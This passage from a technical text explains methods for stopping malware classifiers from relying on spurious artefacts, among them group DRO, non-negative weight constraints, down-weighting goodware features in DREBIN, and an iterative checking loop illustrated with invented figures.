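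*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) corrects training with pairs of examples that differ only in the spurious attribute. It compares how much the learned features contribute to the prediction for each member of a pair, and penalises differences. For malware detection, one program built with two compilers would make a natural pair. Such a pair is more realistic than a copy with one reversed feature, because all the compiler's traces change together, but the developer needs the source code to build it.

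### Training for the worst group

Average accuracy hides errors on rare combinations of label and artefact. In the 2,000-file example, the rule based on the artefact is 92.5% accurate overall, but it is wrong on all 100 goodware files without the artefact and all 50 malicious files with it, so its accuracy on the worst group is zero. If the behaviour is equally common with and without the artefact, a rule based on it is right on 90% of the goodware and 40% of the malware, whether or not the artefact is present. The behaviour is therefore the better feature by worst-group accuracy, at 40%.

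Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train models on this criterion. Their method, group DRO, minimises

max_g E[ℓ | g]

where E[ℓ | g] is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight, which it increases when the group's loss is high, and then adjusts the model in proportion to these weights. Unlike the fixed weights of the earlier formula, they change as training proceeds.

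The table compares group DRO with ordinary training and with fixed weights that make all groups count equally. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

| Task and spurious feature | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land birds; background | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair; gender | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
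| Relation between two sentences; words such as "never" | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Fixed weights did nearly as well on the two image tasks but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the sentence task.

These gains depended on strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large network weights or an early end to training. Without it, group DRO left accuracy for the worst group on the hair task unchanged at 41.1%. A large network can memorise almost every training example, including the rare ones. The training loss is then close to zero in all groups, so changing how much each group counts has almost no effect. The same problem would affect the reweighting formula in a network such as MalConv.

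Rare groups may also be too small for any of these methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies on image datasets. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender conclude that the shortage of rare-group images makes tuning unreliable.

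Methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and a method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered training images much as CAIPI does, was the most consistent, and the only one of the five that did not need each image labelled by group. The automatic tool that Delzer and Bender used to find the groups had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

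A program can check every file for a certificate or a Rich header, so developers of malware detectors can assign the groups automatically. Packers and compilers are harder to identify. Both comparisons used only images and text, so whether group DRO helps a malware detector is still an open question.

### Removing evidence of innocence

Several of the artefacts in Windows detectors, including "Microsoft Corporation" and the certificate fragments, counted towards goodware. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, rule out such evidence altogether. In a linear detector with yes-or-no features, they require every weight to be zero or positive:

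file is malware if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D ≥ |b|, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

The bias b is negative, so a file with none of the features is classified as goodware. The size of b sets how much evidence a malware verdict requires. Training still uses features typical of goodware to set b, but it pushes their weights to zero, so their presence cannot lower a file's malware score. The method is easy to implement because the program only has to set any negative weight to zero after each training step.

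Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to n-gram models and MalConv, using 2 million training files. Adding harmless content to malware then almost never changed the verdict. They expect some loss of ordinary accuracy in most applications, because the detector has less information. Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried to recover the lost accuracy with softer restrictions in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*.

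The guarantee is less certain for networks that read raw bytes. *MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) reports that later studies found added content could still mislead the constrained MalConv. No byte value naturally means "absent", so adding a byte can lower a value inside the network as well as raise it. *MAL2GCN* instead applies the constraint to counts of system functions and strings in each part of a program, and reports high accuracy on Windows malware.

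The constraint only removes spurious features with negative weights, so a packer that is common in malware keeps its positive weight. An artefact of goodware can also still influence the detector if the feature list includes its absence, for example as a field that is 1 when a file has no certificate, because that field can have a positive weight. A detector trained on Group A could also give positive weights to harmless traces of other publishers' tools, which would separate Microsoft files from the rest almost as well.

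Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020), in *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, use a milder method on Android apps. They trained DREBIN on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 from 2018 and 2019, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. If a feature occurs in more harmless than malicious training apps, they divide its value by the difference between the two counts. One such feature, a function that saves users from logging in again, was in 50% of the harmless training apps and 2% of the malicious ones. The difference is about 3,150 apps, so the feature's value falls from 1 to about 0.0003. It would need a weight about 3,150 times larger to have the same influence as before, and the penalty on large weights prevents this, so the method in effect deletes the strongest signs that an app is harmless.

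To test the result, the team combined each malicious test app with a randomly chosen harmless one. The combined app still contains the malicious code, so its classification should not change.

| Test | Measure | Original DREBIN | Goodware features reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apps | Malware detected | 94% | 93% |
| Ordinary apps | F1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Combined apps | Malware detected | 67% | 88% |
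| Combined apps | F1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The change lowered detection by one percentage point on ordinary apps and raised it by 21 points on combined ones. This is the clearest evidence from malware classifiers that a developer can remove a harmful dependence with little loss of detection. However, the method reduces the influence of every feature that is more common in goodware, whether it is an artefact or real behaviour, such as showing notifications. The test apps also came from the same sources as the training apps, so a mark of the malware's source could have helped keep the scores high.

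### The checking loop

Because another trace can take the place of the one removed, a single round is rarely enough. A developer can repeat the following steps:

1. Choose a group of related features that reviewers have labelled as artefacts, and apply one remedy to the whole group.
2. Retrain the detector on several different samples.
3. Repeat the cross-source test, and record the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.
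4. Repeat the intervention test, first on the artefact just removed and then on the features that now rank highest.
5. Send the new leading features to the reviewers. If they find more artefacts, return to the first step.

The invented figures below show how the rounds might go. The fourth column shows how much the average malware score of harmless files rises when the developer strips their certificates.

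| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | New source: malware detected / goodware flagged | Rise in score | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 96% / 45% | 0.40 | Time-stamping n-gram |
| Without this n-gram | 98% | 96% / 44% | 0.38 | Another certificate n-gram |
| Without the whole certificate | 95% | 93% / 21% | 0 | Publisher's name |
| Also without the version block | 91% | 90% / 9% | 0 | Import of a network function |

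Deleting one n-gram changed almost nothing except which feature topped the list. Removing the whole certificate cut the false alarm rate by more than half and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. The score no longer rises in the third row, but only because the certificate is no longer in the detector's input. The detector still flags 21% of goodware, which shows the developer that a problem remains. After a penalty or reweighting, the artefact is still in the input, so the intervention test shows how much the detector depends on it.

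Across the table, accuracy on the new source rises from 75.5% to 90.5%, while accuracy on the ordinary test falls by 7 points. A developer who chose among the four detectors by the ordinary test would keep one of the first two. Choosing by accuracy on the new source is better, but after several rounds the choices will have adapted to that source too, so a further source kept aside until the end gives a fairer final figure.

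Published malware studies cover parts of this loop. Chow and colleagues matched the sources and tested across markets, but did not remove features and check which features replaced them. Cao and colleagues changed the features and ran an intervention test, but did not test across sources.

Ross and colleagues suggest stopping the retraining when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. In their experiment with coloured images, only two rules could separate the classes, and a network that had to avoid both did no better than guessing. A static detector can also do no better than guessing, as happened on the programs that Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted. Further retraining on the same features will not help then, and the developer needs other evidence, such as a record of what the program does when it runs.
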